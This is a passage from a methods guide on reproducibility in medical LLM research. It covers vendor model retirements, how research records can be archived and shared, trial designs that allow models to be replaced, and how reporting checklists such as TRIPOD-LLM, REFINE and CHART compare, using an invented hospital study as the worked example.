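The invented hospital team could write: "Supplement 3 contains the full prompt. Before fine-tuning, we compared ten wordings on the tuning notes and kept the one with the highest AUROC. The two of us who wrote them had not seen the test notes. We set the temperature to 0 and the seed to 11, and used the probability of 'yes' relative to 'no' as the risk score. We ran the whole test once a day from 10 to 14 March, with a separate request for every note. We report the average AUROC of the five runs because the hospital would query the model once per patient. The average was 0.87 (range 0.869 to 0.871; 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.90, from resampling patients). Pairs of runs gave the same yes-or-no prediction for 99.0% of notes. We took deaths from the hospital record and did not use a model to grade the predictions."

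## When the model is withdrawn or superseded

The hospital team's five daily runs gave almost the same AUROC, but nobody will be able to repeat them after OpenAI shuts down gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which it plans to do on 14 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions will be shut down with their base model. The team may also be unable to fine-tune a successor at OpenAI, which closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and won't let existing customers start new jobs after 6 January 2027.

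### How many papers this affects

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how common this is. They searched PubMed for research articles from 2022 onwards and used GPT-4o to find abstracts of studies that had applied an existing, named model. They merged spelling variants and dropped bare names such as "ChatGPT" and "Claude", which could mean several models. Then they looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most-used models in the vendors' documents. This left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, counting each model once per paper.

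Commercial closed models made up 77.7% of the mentions and open-weight models 12.2%. The rest were products with no version to track, such as OpenEvidence. In 2.9% of mentions (256), the model had already been retired when the paper appeared. Including models due to be retired within two years brings the share to 41.6%. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 16 months, and a third of the papers that name it (57 of 172) were published after its withdrawal.

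Wolfrath and colleagues read only abstracts, so a paper may name an exact snapshot in its full text. They also left out mentions of "ChatGPT" without a version, which excludes many of the studies that are hardest to repeat. Two people checked 50 of the extractions and found them 96.2% accurate. The paper gives two figures for the number of abstracts searched, 61,077 and 65,955, and two end dates, but neither discrepancy affects the retirement percentages.

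### Which models have gone

Wolfrath and colleagues consulted the vendors' lists in July 2026, when several of the most-used models were due to retire that autumn. By 5 December, this had happened:

| Model | Mentions | Date listed in July | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,466 | 23 October 2026 | Shut down |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,256 | 23 October 2026 | Shut down |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 102 | 23 October 2026 | Shut down |
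| o1 | 96 | 23 October 2026 | Shut down |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 20 October 2026 | Gemini API sends requests to another model |
| GPT-5 | 170 | 11 December 2026 | Still due on 11 December |
| GPT-4o | 1,302 | None | First snapshot shut down, others due on 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | 124 | None | Due on 14 January 2027 |

Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) reported the October shutdown four days after it happened, and endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software support ends, lists the same four OpenAI models as ended. Those four account for 44% of all mentions. Models withdrawn by July account for another 898 mentions, which brings the share for withdrawn models to 54%. If OpenAI keeps to its shutdown dates, that share will reach about 72% by mid-January.

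The 41.6% is therefore also out of date. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had no retirement date as of July, and counting them could raise the figure to as much as 58%, depending on how many of those papers appeared after 14 January 2025.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It announced the GPT-4o withdrawal date only three months ahead, so a research team shouldn't plan on six months' notice.

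Snapshots in the same model family can be withdrawn on different dates. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the snapshot gpt-4-0314 was withdrawn in March 2026, seven months before gpt-4-0613. Studies that used GPT-4o through the chat window lost access even earlier. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* dates its removal from ChatGPT to 13 February 2026, eleven months before its API withdrawal date.

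A request for a withdrawn model typically returns an error on Google's cloud platform. But on the separate Gemini API, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. A team repeating a Gemini 2.5 Pro study this month could get a complete set of answers from a different model and publish them as a failed replication. The switch also removes sampling settings, so the team couldn't follow a protocol that specifies a temperature of zero.

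Google had closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new users even earlier, on 18 September, while stating that the models were not deprecated. Many teams that might want to check someone else's result would have been new users.

### How old the models are when studies appear

A model can be out of date long before its vendor withdraws it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured this as evaluation lag, the number of quarters between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. In the 5,775 records for which they could calculate it, the mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

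Some of that rise was inevitable, because a model family with no new releases gets one quarter older every quarter. If researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of families, the mean would have reached 10.92. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared the two rates of increase and estimate that moving to newer models offset 56% of the drift.

Randomised trials test older models than most other studies do. The models named in trials had been released a median of seven quarters earlier, compared with one quarter for preprints. After adjustment for publication date, the trials' models were 4.6 quarters older than those in other empirical studies (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 5.6). The size of this gap is uncertain, because an analysis of means instead of medians found a gap of only 1.6 quarters, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

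Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the choice of model, more than the length of trials, explains why trials use older models. Of the 58 trials that named a model, 62% named a family with no release since the start of 2024, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies that named a family still under development, the trials' models were 0.02 quarters older than those in other studies (−0.50 to 0.55). That comparison includes only 22 trials, half of which name GPT-4.

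The analysis also can't separate a team's choice of model from the length of its trial, because it doesn't have the date on which each trial settled on its model. If a team chose ChatGPT in January 2023, when it was new, and published in 2025, the analysis treats this as choosing a discontinued model, although the delay came from the length of the trial. A study that names GPT-4 is assigned the newest GPT-4 release at the time of publication, whichever snapshot it used, so a long trial of a family still under development looks more up to date than it was. And because "ChatGPT" and GPT-3.5 count as one family, a trial that ran on GPT-4o but mentions only "ChatGPT" looks older than it was.

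### What the result is still worth

OpenAI has shut down the models used in Brodeur and colleagues' diagnostic study. It shut down o1-preview, which solved the journal cases, in July 2025, nine months before the paper came out in *Science*. It shut down o1, which the team tested on real emergency patients, in October 2026. Nobody can rerun either experiment through the standard API. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but few researchers could rely on that.

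If a team has kept its model's outputs, others can still regrade them. For example, the audit of Nananukul and Kejriwal's exam questions faulted 65 that every main model had missed. If physicians confirmed these faults and dropped those 65 from the 3,076 questions, a model that scored 80.0% would score 81.7%, and nobody would have to query it again. But regrading can't show how the model would have responded to a different prompt or patient.

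A comparison between the arms of a study may hold up better than the scores themselves, depending on what the arms were. If a structured prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, it can't add ten percentage points to a newer model that already scores 95%. A finding about the doctors, such as a habit of ignoring correct advice, is more likely to last because the doctors are still practising. A ranking of two withdrawn models is of little use to anyone choosing a model today.

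Another team can also put the same cases to a current model. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this when they reused a sample of 1,000 questions from an earlier evaluation. It works much better if the first team published a result for every case. Take 400 invented cases:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 300 | 20 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 40 |

The old model scores 80% and the new one 85%. Calculated from the results for each case, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 1.2 to 8.8 percentage points. Calculated from only the two totals, it is −0.3 to 10.3, so the improvement could be due to chance. The totals also don't identify the 20 cases that only the old model got right, which a hospital should read before it switches. The comparison is fair only if the test cases were not added to the new model's training text.

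### Leaving a record that others can check

Nine days before GPT-3.5 Turbo's shutdown, somebody on OpenAI's community forum asked for archived outputs and logs from one of its old snapshots. A month later the request had no replies. A team can save others this trouble:

1. Store every raw output exactly as it arrived, including refusals and errors, with a case number and a run number. A list of extracted answers is not enough, because the mistake may lie in the extraction.
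2. Store the prompts and inputs in plain files outside the vendor's platform. OpenAI scheduled both its stored-prompt feature and its evaluation dashboard to shut down on 30 November 2026.
3. Log the time, the model name and the settings of every request. Nananukul and Kejriwal deposited such a log for each run.
4. Include the scripts that sent the requests, read the answers and calculated the scores, with software versions.
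5. Record each grading decision, the rubric and who or what made the decision. If two clinicians disagreed, keep both of their original verdicts.
6. For an open-weight model, archive the weights (the model's numerical parameters) if the licence allows it.
7. Deposit everything in a repository that gives each version a permanent identifier. Then ask a colleague who did not work on the study to rebuild the main results from the deposit alone.

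The two studies of ageing models differ in how easily their own work can be repeated. Wolfrath and colleagues offer their code on request and do not mention depositing the extracted model names. They extracted the names with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the same snapshot the invented team used, through Microsoft's cloud service. That service may keep the snapshot available for longer, but once it is withdrawn, nobody can repeat the extraction. Bin Tareaf and colleagues used fixed search patterns and no language model. They deposited their code, their table of release dates and an index of the records, and their scripts regenerate every statistic in one pass.

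### When the inputs are patient records

A hospital usually can't post its patients' notes online. Under the US privacy law HIPAA, it may share de-identified records if it removes 18 listed kinds of identifier or if an expert determines that the risk of re-identification is very small. HIPAA also lets it share a "limited data set", which can keep dates and towns, for research under a signed agreement. Under the European Union's data protection law, replacing names with codes generally doesn't make records anonymous if somebody holds the key. Ethics committees and hospitals often set stricter terms.

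The outputs need the same care as the inputs, because a model's answer often repeats details from the note. The weights of a model fine-tuned on patient records need it too, since Li and colleagues found that such a model can reproduce patients' names.

Controlled access is the usual compromise. MIMIC, for example, requires researchers to complete training in research ethics and sign a data use agreement before they download notes. A hospital that can't let records leave may let outside researchers analyse them on its own computers. This protects patients reasonably well, but researchers can check the record only as long as somebody at the hospital answers requests.

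Researchers can share synthetic cases with anyone. Readers can use them to run the scripts and see what the inputs looked like, and other teams can try them on a new model. Performance on these cases is weak evidence of accuracy on real patients, whose notes are longer and messier. Having clinicians write the cases from scratch is safest, because a language model may copy details from real notes when rewriting them.

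The invented team's statement could read: "We have deposited our scripts, prompts and a table with the outcome, risk score and prediction for each of the 10,019 test notes in each run. The table contains no note text or dates. The deposit also contains 50 fictitious admission notes, written by two clinicians, and the model's outputs for them. The real notes and raw outputs are on the hospital's server, where researchers with ethics approval can analyse them under a signed agreement until at least 2037. We have published a cryptographic hash of each withheld file. We could not archive the fine-tuned weights because OpenAI does not release them."

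### Whether to require open-weight models

Wolfrath and colleagues recommend open-weight models for work that has to stay reproducible for years, such as regulatory submissions, with the weights archived alongside the paper. This is practical for a model with 4 billion parameters, which takes up about 8 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and fits on a memory stick. Sugihara and colleagues add that a hospital running its own copy keeps control of its data and can log everything the system does.

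But Sugihara and colleagues also find that commercial models tend to be better at complex reasoning and at following a strict output format. The models that are easiest to keep are often the weakest. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, each provider's smaller model scored on average 8.7 points lower than its larger one, and only two of the six smaller models passed the human-expert mark on licensing questions. Open-weight models don't have to be small, but few hospitals could run DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, even if they stored it.

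The best argument against requiring archived models is that doctors and patients mostly use commercial products. If a journal refused to publish studies of those products, its papers would be easier to repeat but would cover systems that fewer people use. It makes more sense to ask authors who test a commercial model to also run an archived open-weight model on the same cases. Anyone could then rerun at least that part of the study, and if they got the original scores, the cases and the scoring code would probably be sound.

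Vendors could also preserve their own models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It hopes to make past models available again, but acknowledges in *Model deprecations* that researchers currently lose access to them for comparative studies. Without that access, people outside the company can't use the preserved weights to repeat a result.

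### Trials in which the model can change

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trials could either commit to the newest model at registration and adapt, or treat the model as a replaceable part, but they don't work out a design.

The protocol defines the intervention as a service, specifying what the model does, what data it receives, who reads its output and when. It also sets a rule for replacing the model. For example, a new model may take over only if it does at least as well as the current one on 300 local cases kept for this purpose, and if clinicians find no new kind of dangerous error. The people who decide whether to replace the model must not have seen the trial's results so far. The team then switches every site on the same day and records which model each patient's doctor used.

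Patients have to be randomised to care with or without the model throughout, so that each model has its own control group. In this invented trial of 1,200 patients, the outcome is a correct diagnosis within a day:

| | With the model | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, 600 patients | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Second model, 600 patients | 78% | 66% | 12 points |

Comparing the second model with the first control group would give a difference of 18 points, but 6 of those come from a general improvement at the hospital. When each model is compared with the control group from its own period, the average difference is 11 points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 16), so the service helped. It is unclear whether the second model helped more than the first, because the 2-point gap between them has an interval from about −8 to 12. A trial has to be much larger to estimate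 each model's effect separately.

This design doesn't suit every trial. If a regulator is to approve one fixed version, the trial has to test that version from start to finish, so the team should check the model's retirement date before recruiting anyone. OpenAI's API lists a shutdown date for each model that has one. But a trial that began on GPT-4o in September 2026 with six months of recruitment ahead would have found no shutdown date listed for its snapshot, and it will lose the model in January. Any trial of a commercial model therefore needs a replacement rule in its protocol.

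## Choosing and completing a reporting checklist

A reporting checklist is an agreed list of facts that a paper of a given kind must state. Authors usually fill it in by giving the page where each fact appears, and some journals ask for the completed checklist with the manuscript. Most of the facts recommended in the previous sections are on at least one checklist for LLM studies, but no single checklist has them all.

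A complete checklist doesn't mean the study was sound. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, state that their checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool". A team that writes "we split the data at random by note" has reported its method properly, but notes from the same patient can still end up in both the training and test sets. To judge the method, a reviewer needs a risk-of-bias tool, such as PROBAST+AI for prediction models. The reviewer answers questions about the participants, inputs, outcome and analysis, then rates how likely the result is to be misleading.

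### How experts agree on a list

Most large checklists are developed through a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposed items separately, usually see how the others voted, and rate again. The biggest such survey so far for LLM studies was for CHART, a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice. The CHART Collaborative (2025, *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*) began by reviewing 137 of these studies, from which it drew 120 candidate items. It invited 1,043 people to rate them, and 531 took part in both rounds. A panel of 48, including four patients, then settled the final list in 12 hours of meetings. Finally, researchers tried out the draft on published studies.

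TRIPOD-LLM was developed more quickly. Its developers sent one survey to 56 people and got 26 replies, 20 of them from people who worked mainly in AI, informatics or language processing. A panel settled the list in online meetings on two days in April 2024. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that the speed may have limited the consensus and the breadth of input.

A Delphi survey measures what its participants think a paper should report, not whether an item helps readers spot a flawed study. It can also make lists longer. For REFINE, a 2026 checklist, an item stayed if at least 75% of the panel wanted to keep it, with or without changes. All 39 draft items passed in the first round, and the final list has 44.

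### TRIPOD-LLM

TRIPOD-LLM came out in January 2025. It extends TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for prediction models, to most other uses of LLMs, such as summarising notes or answering questions. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, although the printed table has 49 rows.

Authors complete only the checklist items that apply to their study. They first choose one or more of four study designs: building or substantially fine-tuning a model, developing a new method, evaluating an existing model, and evaluating a model in a healthcare setting. They then choose the task, such as classification (which includes multiple-choice exams), summarisation or forecasting an outcome. The project's website removes the items that don't apply. The developers count 14 main items and 32 subitems that apply to every study.

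These items matter most for the problems in the previous sections:

| Item | Wording, in brief | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 5c | "the date of the oldest and newest item of text", for development and evaluation data | All studies |
| 6a | "the LLM name, version, and last date of training" | All studies |
| 6c | "inference settings (e.g., seed, temperature, max token length, penalties)" | All designs except evaluation in a healthcare setting |
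| 7c | "the date of inference for closed-source LLMs" | Both kinds of evaluation |
| 14e, 14f | Availability of the data and of "the code to reproduce the study results" | All studies |
| 16b | Key dates, characteristics and sample size for "development/evaluation splits" | Both kinds of evaluation, if they use patient data |
| 16d | "the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis" | Both kinds of evaluation, if they use patient data |

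The last column has some odd gaps. If a hospital reports on a model in daily use and chooses only the healthcare-setting design, it isn't shown item 6c and so needn't give the temperature setting. Under item 7c, authors need to give run dates only if the model is closed, but an open-weight model served by another company can also change without notice. Authors should answer both items even if the website removes them.

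The article also recommends stating whether the model was frozen or could change while the team collected its data, although its checklist has no item on this.

TRIPOD-LLM is a living document, and its developers planned for a panel to consider changes every three months. The EQUATOR Network, which keeps a library of health-research reporting guidelines, last updated its TRIPOD-LLM entry on 10 January 2025, so authors shouldn't rely on it for later revisions. They should take the current version from the project's website and state which version they used.

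### Can a paper with patient overlap pass?

TRIPOD-LLM has no item for reporting that no patient is in both the training and the test data. The first version of the invented admission-note study, which shuffled 50,000 notes from 36,000 patients, could therefore satisfy the checklist with notes from the same patient in both sets.

For item 5a, the team must report the sources of the training, tuning and evaluation data, and it can state that they all came from one hospital. For item 16a, a count of "documents/questions/participants" is enough, so the team can report 35,000, 5,000 and 10,000 notes. The separate checklist for abstracts covers data splits and whether the evaluation data were held out, and the team can truthfully write that it held out 10,000 notes. The glossary doesn't help much either, because it defines data leakage as the use of test data in training, and a different note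 from the same patient arguably isn't test data.

Only item 16d could reveal the overlap, because it requires participant numbers. With one or two notes per patient, the random 70/10/20 split would put about 28,140 patients in the training set, 4,860 in the tuning set and 9,440 in the test set. These add up to 42,440, but the hospital had only 36,000 patients, so about 6,440 of them must be in two sets. A reader can find the problem by adding up the numbers, but not by checking only that every item has an answer.

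The MI-CLAIM-GEN checklist explicitly covers whether data is split by patient. In the preprint, *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the item on the independence of the training, validation and test sets ends "and data is split at the patient level". Authors should complete the later journal version, *The MI-CLAIM-GEN checklist for generative artificial intelligence in health*, whose wording may differ.

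MI-CLAIM-GEN also grades how much a team shares. Tier 1 is all the code and data, including every prompt tried. Tier 2A is the code with synthetic data, Tier 2B is the code alone, and Tier 3 is neither code nor data. A tier is more informative than a statement that data are "available on request" because readers can tell what is available to rerun.

### MI-CLEAR-LLM

MI-CLEAR-LLM is narrower than TRIPOD-LLM. It covers only studies of a model's accuracy, and only how the team specified, reached, adapted and tested the model. The 2024 version by Park and colleagues had six items, written mainly for commercial chatbots. The Park and colleagues update of 2025 has eight categories and also covers APIs and local copies:

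| Category in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|
| Model identification | Adds the source of the weights and the commit hash for local models |
| Access mode | New: chat window, API or local copy, and why |
| Input data type | New |
| Adaptation strategy | New: whether the team changed the model's parameters |
| Prompt optimization | Now includes the full prompt text, once a separate item, and a summary of the versions tried |
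| Prompt execution | Adds whether API requests were independent, and the script if feasible |
| Stochasticity management | Much the same: settings, number of runs, how the team combined them, and agreement between runs |
| Independence of test data | Wider, as described below |

The 2024 item on independence called for teams to state whether they had used any test data in training or prompt development, and to give the web addresses of any test questions found online. The new version calls for "clear disclosure of any overlap" between the test data and the training or adaptation data, and for the nature and source of the adaptation and test data. For online questions, it also covers whether they are accessible and whether they may have been in the model's training data. It is a good item for exam studies, but for patient records it has the same weakness as TRIPOD-LLM, because a team could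 read "overlap" to mean the same note rather than the same patient.

The articles describe no Delphi survey for either version of the checklist. Five people wrote the first version and seven wrote the second, relying on their own judgement and the literature. That is a weaker basis than CHART's, but the checklist is short and is more specific about repeated runs than TRIPOD-LLM, which only mentions "consistency of outputs" in brackets.

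### REFINE and CHART

*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) covers models that handle images as well as text. REFINE has 44 items in six sections: model specification, prompt design, stochasticity control, dataset integrity, output evaluation and implementation. Each item comes with instructions, and authors answer yes, partial, no or not applicable.

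Item 4.10 covers data splits more fully than any other item in these lists. It distinguishes training data, fine-tuning data, test data from the same institution and test data from a different one. Teams also describe how they kept these sets independent, "e.g., separation by patient ID, study date, or site". Those three methods are not equivalent. If a team trains on admissions up to 2022 and tests on those from 2023, anyone admitted in both periods is in both sets, yet "by study date" would still be an acceptable answer.

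Other items are useful for exam studies, such as item 4.4, which covers when the dataset became public and whether the same team or institution has used the data before.

Specialists in AI for radiology made up 68% of REFINE's developers, and nobody outside the group tested the checklist before its release. Mese and colleagues plan to revise it every two years.

CHART has 12 items and 39 subitems. Authors use it to report the name and version identifier of the model and the chatbot, and the date of their release or last update. Its most practical feature is a one-page diagram with blanks for the query dates, the number of chat sessions, the location and the language. A team that repeated its queries also fills in the number of repeats, when they took place, and the number of discrepancies found. Authors can give the location of the data, code and model parameters under item 12e. *Appendix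 A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram* shows this item in a form completed for a real study.

### What the checklists cover

In this table, "required" means an item, or the guidance published with it, lists the fact by name as something to report. "Implied" means a careful answer to a broader item would reveal the fact. "Omitted" means a paper can satisfy the whole checklist without reporting it. Numbers in brackets are item numbers.

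| | TRIPOD-LLM | MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025) | REFINE | MI-CLAIM-GEN (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient overlap | Implied (5a, 16b, 16d) | Implied | Implied (4.10) | Required |
| Label leakage | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Benchmark contamination | Implied (5c, 6a) | Required | Required (4.4) | Required |
| External validation | Implied (16b) | Implied | Required (4.10) | Implied |
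| Snapshot | Implied (6a) | Implied | Implied (1.1) | Implied |
| Run dates | Required for closed models (7c) | Required for closed models | Omitted, unless the release date is unknown (1.1) | Omitted |
| Settings | Required (6c) | Required | Required (3.1) | Required |
| Repeated runs | Implied (6c) | Required | Required (3.2, 5.6) | Omitted |

In the external validation row, "Required" means that the paper must describe any external test data. None of these checklists can make a team test its model at a second hospital.

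The worst gap is label leakage. All four checklists have an item on where the data came from, but none covers when each input entered the record relative to the outcome. A report on a model that predicts death from the billing code for cardiac arrest could satisfy all four. Risk-of-bias tools do better. PROBAST, the 2019 tool that PROBAST+AI updates, includes a question on whether all the inputs would be available when the model is meant to be used. Authors should therefore add the statement that Ramadan and colleagues recommend on the source and time of each input.

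Every checklist asks for a version in some form, but the row on snapshots is stricter because many authors would count "GPT-4o" as a version. MI-CLEAR-LLM asks for minor version details only "ideally", and REFINE's instructions accept either "5" or the dated identifier as the version of GPT-5. Authors who want others to be able to repeat their study have to report more than the checklists require.

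### Are there too many?

*Reporting guidelines in medical artificial intelligence*, a 2024 systematic review, found 26 guidelines, 12 of them each specific to one field, such as dermatology or dental research. TRIPOD-LLM, CHART and REFINE have come out since.

Authors who complete more than one checklist answer the same question several times. A more serious problem is that the checklists use the same words differently. In MI-CLAIM-GEN, "validation" data are the cases a team uses to choose its prompt, but to many clinicians validation means the final test on new patients. A reader could therefore mistake a score from prompt tuning for a test result, and REFINE avoids using the word for a dataset for this reason. Having many checklists also lets authors pick a lenient one. For example, a team that ran its model once could submit MI-CLAIM-GEN, which has no item on repeated runs.

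Specialised checklists fill some gaps. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 24-item checklist for studies of medical summaries, covers how the team produced its reference summaries and whether experts agreed on them. This matters because two good doctors can summarise the same record differently, and a model's score depends on whose summary it is compared with. TRIPOD-LLM has only one item specific to summarisation, which covers how the team processed the text beforehand.

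But the extra items are easier to justify than a separate checklist. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, written by a team from one centre in Moscow, compares its list with six others and concludes that it alone addresses invented statements (hallucinations) and the checking of models used as graders. A journal accepted it on 31 January 2026, one day before another journal accepted REFINE. REFINE asks for hallucination rates and any use of a model as a grader, but not for evidence that the grader is accurate.

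The critics are right that there are too many separate lists, and TRIPOD-LLM's modules are a better way to add specialised items. A summarisation module, for example, could include the questions about reference summaries, so authors of other studies would not see them. But the table also shows that keeping only one of the current lists would lose some items, so most authors will need two for now.

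### Which to use

If the journal names a checklist, authors have to complete that one. Otherwise, the choice depends on what the paper claims:

| The study tests | Main checklist |
|---|---|
| Exam answers, or a model that predicts outcomes, sorts notes or writes documents | TRIPOD-LLM |
| A chatbot's health advice or summaries of medical evidence | CHART |
| A model that reads images as well as text | REFINE |
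| How accurately a model detects a condition, compared with a reference standard | STARD-AI |
| A decision-support system in its first small-scale use with real patients | DECIDE-AI |
| The effect of a model on care, in a randomised trial | CONSORT-AI |

For the model itself, authors should add MI-CLEAR-LLM unless they have already completed REFINE. If they used patient records, they should also add the patient-level item from MI-CLAIM-GEN and the statement on input times.

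The first two rows follow *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications*, in which Huo, Collins and colleagues advise choosing a checklist by the aim of the research. All four authors helped to write CHART, and Collins also worked on TRIPOD-LLM, but the division is sensible. They also recommend GAMER for papers written with help from a language model. This is separate from testing a model, so a paper may need both GAMER and a checklist for the study itself.

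Some studies fit two rows. A study of a model that reads chest X-rays and reports to detect pneumonia needs STARD-AI for the comparison with the reference standard, and REFINE for the model. If the same model instead predicts which patients will need a ventilator next week, STARD-AI no longer fits, because the claim is about a future outcome. TRIPOD+AI, which TRIPOD-LLM extends, would be the better checklist to use with REFINE.

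CONSORT-AI (2020) and DECIDE-AI (2022) were published before most hospitals used LLMs. They cover how a team recruited patients or how clinicians used the system, but include little on prompts or variation between runs. Mese and colleagues therefore suggest using CONSORT-AI for a trial's design and REFINE for its model. Better reporting is needed, since only 27% of the reports in the systematic review *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* gave the system prompt.

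### The admission-note study, item by item

The invented hospital team fine-tuned a model and then tested it on past admissions. In TRIPOD-LLM's terms, it chooses two designs, since "de novo LLM development" includes substantial fine-tuning, and the task is outcome forecasting. This leaves 44 of the 49 rows. The five that disappear concern the quality of generated text, preparation for summarisation, the protocol, registration and patient involvement. (The team should still say whether it had a protocol, because readers will want to know if it chose its outcome and threshold in advance.)

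These are the answers that bear on whether others can trust or repeat the result:

| Item | What the paper states |
|---|---|
| 5a, data sources | Fine-tuning, tuning and test notes came from one teaching hospital, and the external test notes from hospital B. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's training text. |
| 5c, dates of text | Our notes run from January 2019 to December 2023, and hospital B's from January to December 2024. GPT-4o's training text ends in October 2023, and its oldest date is not available. |
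| 6a, model | gpt-4o-2024-08-06, fine-tuned on 3 March 2025. |
| 6c, settings | Temperature 0, seed 11, one request per note, five runs. Pairs of runs gave the same prediction for 99.0% of notes. The full prompt is in Supplement 3. |
| 6e, threshold | The risk score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". We chose the threshold on the tuning notes, to give a specificity of 95%. |
| 7c, outcome and run dates | Death in hospital, more than six hours after arrival. We ran the test from 10 to 14 March 2025, and at hospital B on 21 April 2025. |
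| 9b, prompt data | We compared ten wordings on the tuning notes. Their writers had not seen the test notes. |
| 14e, 14f, data and code | We have deposited the scripts, the prompts, the predictions for each note and 50 fictitious notes. Researchers can apply to analyse the real notes at the hospital. |
| 16d, participants and events | Training: 25,200 patients, 35,012 notes, 702 deaths. Tuning: 3,600 patients, 4,969 notes, 98 deaths. Test: 7,200 patients, 10,019 notes, 201 deaths. Hospital B: 12,000 admissions, 480 deaths. |

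This time, the patient counts for the team's own hospital add up to 36,000, so a reader can confirm there is no overlap.

Authors can't always answer item 5c fully. For example, nobody outside OpenAI knows the oldest text that GPT-4o was trained on. TRIPOD-LLM therefore lets authors who use an existing model cite what the developer has published or state that the information isn't available.

The team then adds two statements that TRIPOD-LLM doesn't ask for:

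- "We split the data by patient and confirmed that no patient was in more than one set." This answers the item in MI-CLAIM-GEN. The team's deposit, with its code and fictitious notes, would count as Tier 2A.
- "The only input was the admission note as the record system had stored it six hours after arrival. We used no later edits and no diagnosis codes from the same stay." This covers label leakage, which none of the four checklists in the comparison mentions.

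"Not applicable" is the right answer when an item doesn't fit the study, such as an item about summarisation in a study that didn't involve it. If the team didn't do something it could have done, such as repeating its runs, the answer is "no". In the completed CHART form, the authors answered "not applicable" to "Provide a study protocol", so readers can't tell whether a protocol existed. TRIPOD-LLM's wording is better because, under it, authors either say where the protocol is or state that they didn't prepare one.

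The team should fill in a first draft of the checklist before it sends any test notes to the model. It can look up the snapshot's training cutoff later, but it may be unable to recover the number of prompts it tried or the date of each run if it didn't record them at the time.

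## Whether checklists change what is published

Authors can leave out most of the items on these checklists and still get their papers published. Several reviews have measured how often this happens, but none can show whether the LLM checklists have changed what is published.

### Radiology papers before and after July 2024

The most direct attempt comes from Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*. They read 246 radiology studies published between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2024, and recorded which facts from TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM each study reported. They then compared studies from before 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM appeared as a preprint, with later ones:

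| Fact reported | All 246 | Before (124) | After (122) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 27.6% | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of access | 35.8% | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Whether the team used an API | 25.2% | 26.6% | 23.8% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Only part of the prompts | 32.9% | 25.8% | 40.2% |
| Number of attempts per query | 22.8% | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| Settings such as temperature | 16.7% | 13.7% | 19.4% |

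(The paper also gives 13.8% for settings in one place, but 16.7% matches its counts for the two periods.)

Every study named its model, but only just over a quarter gave the exact version, and that share hardly changed after July 2024 (p = 0.71). The share of papers that printed their full prompts fell, and this was the only difference that remained significant after correction for 27 comparisons. About two-thirds of the fall came from more papers printing only part of their prompts, and the rest came from more papers printing none.

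This doesn't mean that the checklists failed, because most of these authors had probably finished writing before they could have read either one. The later group covers only five months, so an author who saw the preprint before submitting, and whose paper took five months to appear, would have had to submit within a week of the preprint to be included. MI-CLEAR-LLM went online on 12 September 2024, and the journal version of TRIPOD-LLM came out after the period had ended. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that submission dates would have been better than the publication dates they used. An author who read a checklist in August 2024 also could not have reported query dates if nobody had recorded them.

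The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval for the change in version reporting runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 13. Even without correcting for multiple comparisons, a review would need about 340 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 27% to 37%.

The 21-point fall in the reporting of full prompts is a reason to distrust the comparison. A checklist that asks for full prompts is unlikely to have made authors withhold them, so something else about the papers probably changed. That change could also hide a rise in reporting that the checklists caused.

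Unger, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, judged 23 kidney studies against TRIPOD-LLM and found frequent gaps in the reporting of data, prompts and code. They ran their search on 21 July 2024, four days before the TRIPOD-LLM preprint appeared, so none of the studies could have followed the checklist. Their result is a useful baseline for later reviews but does not measure the checklist's effect.

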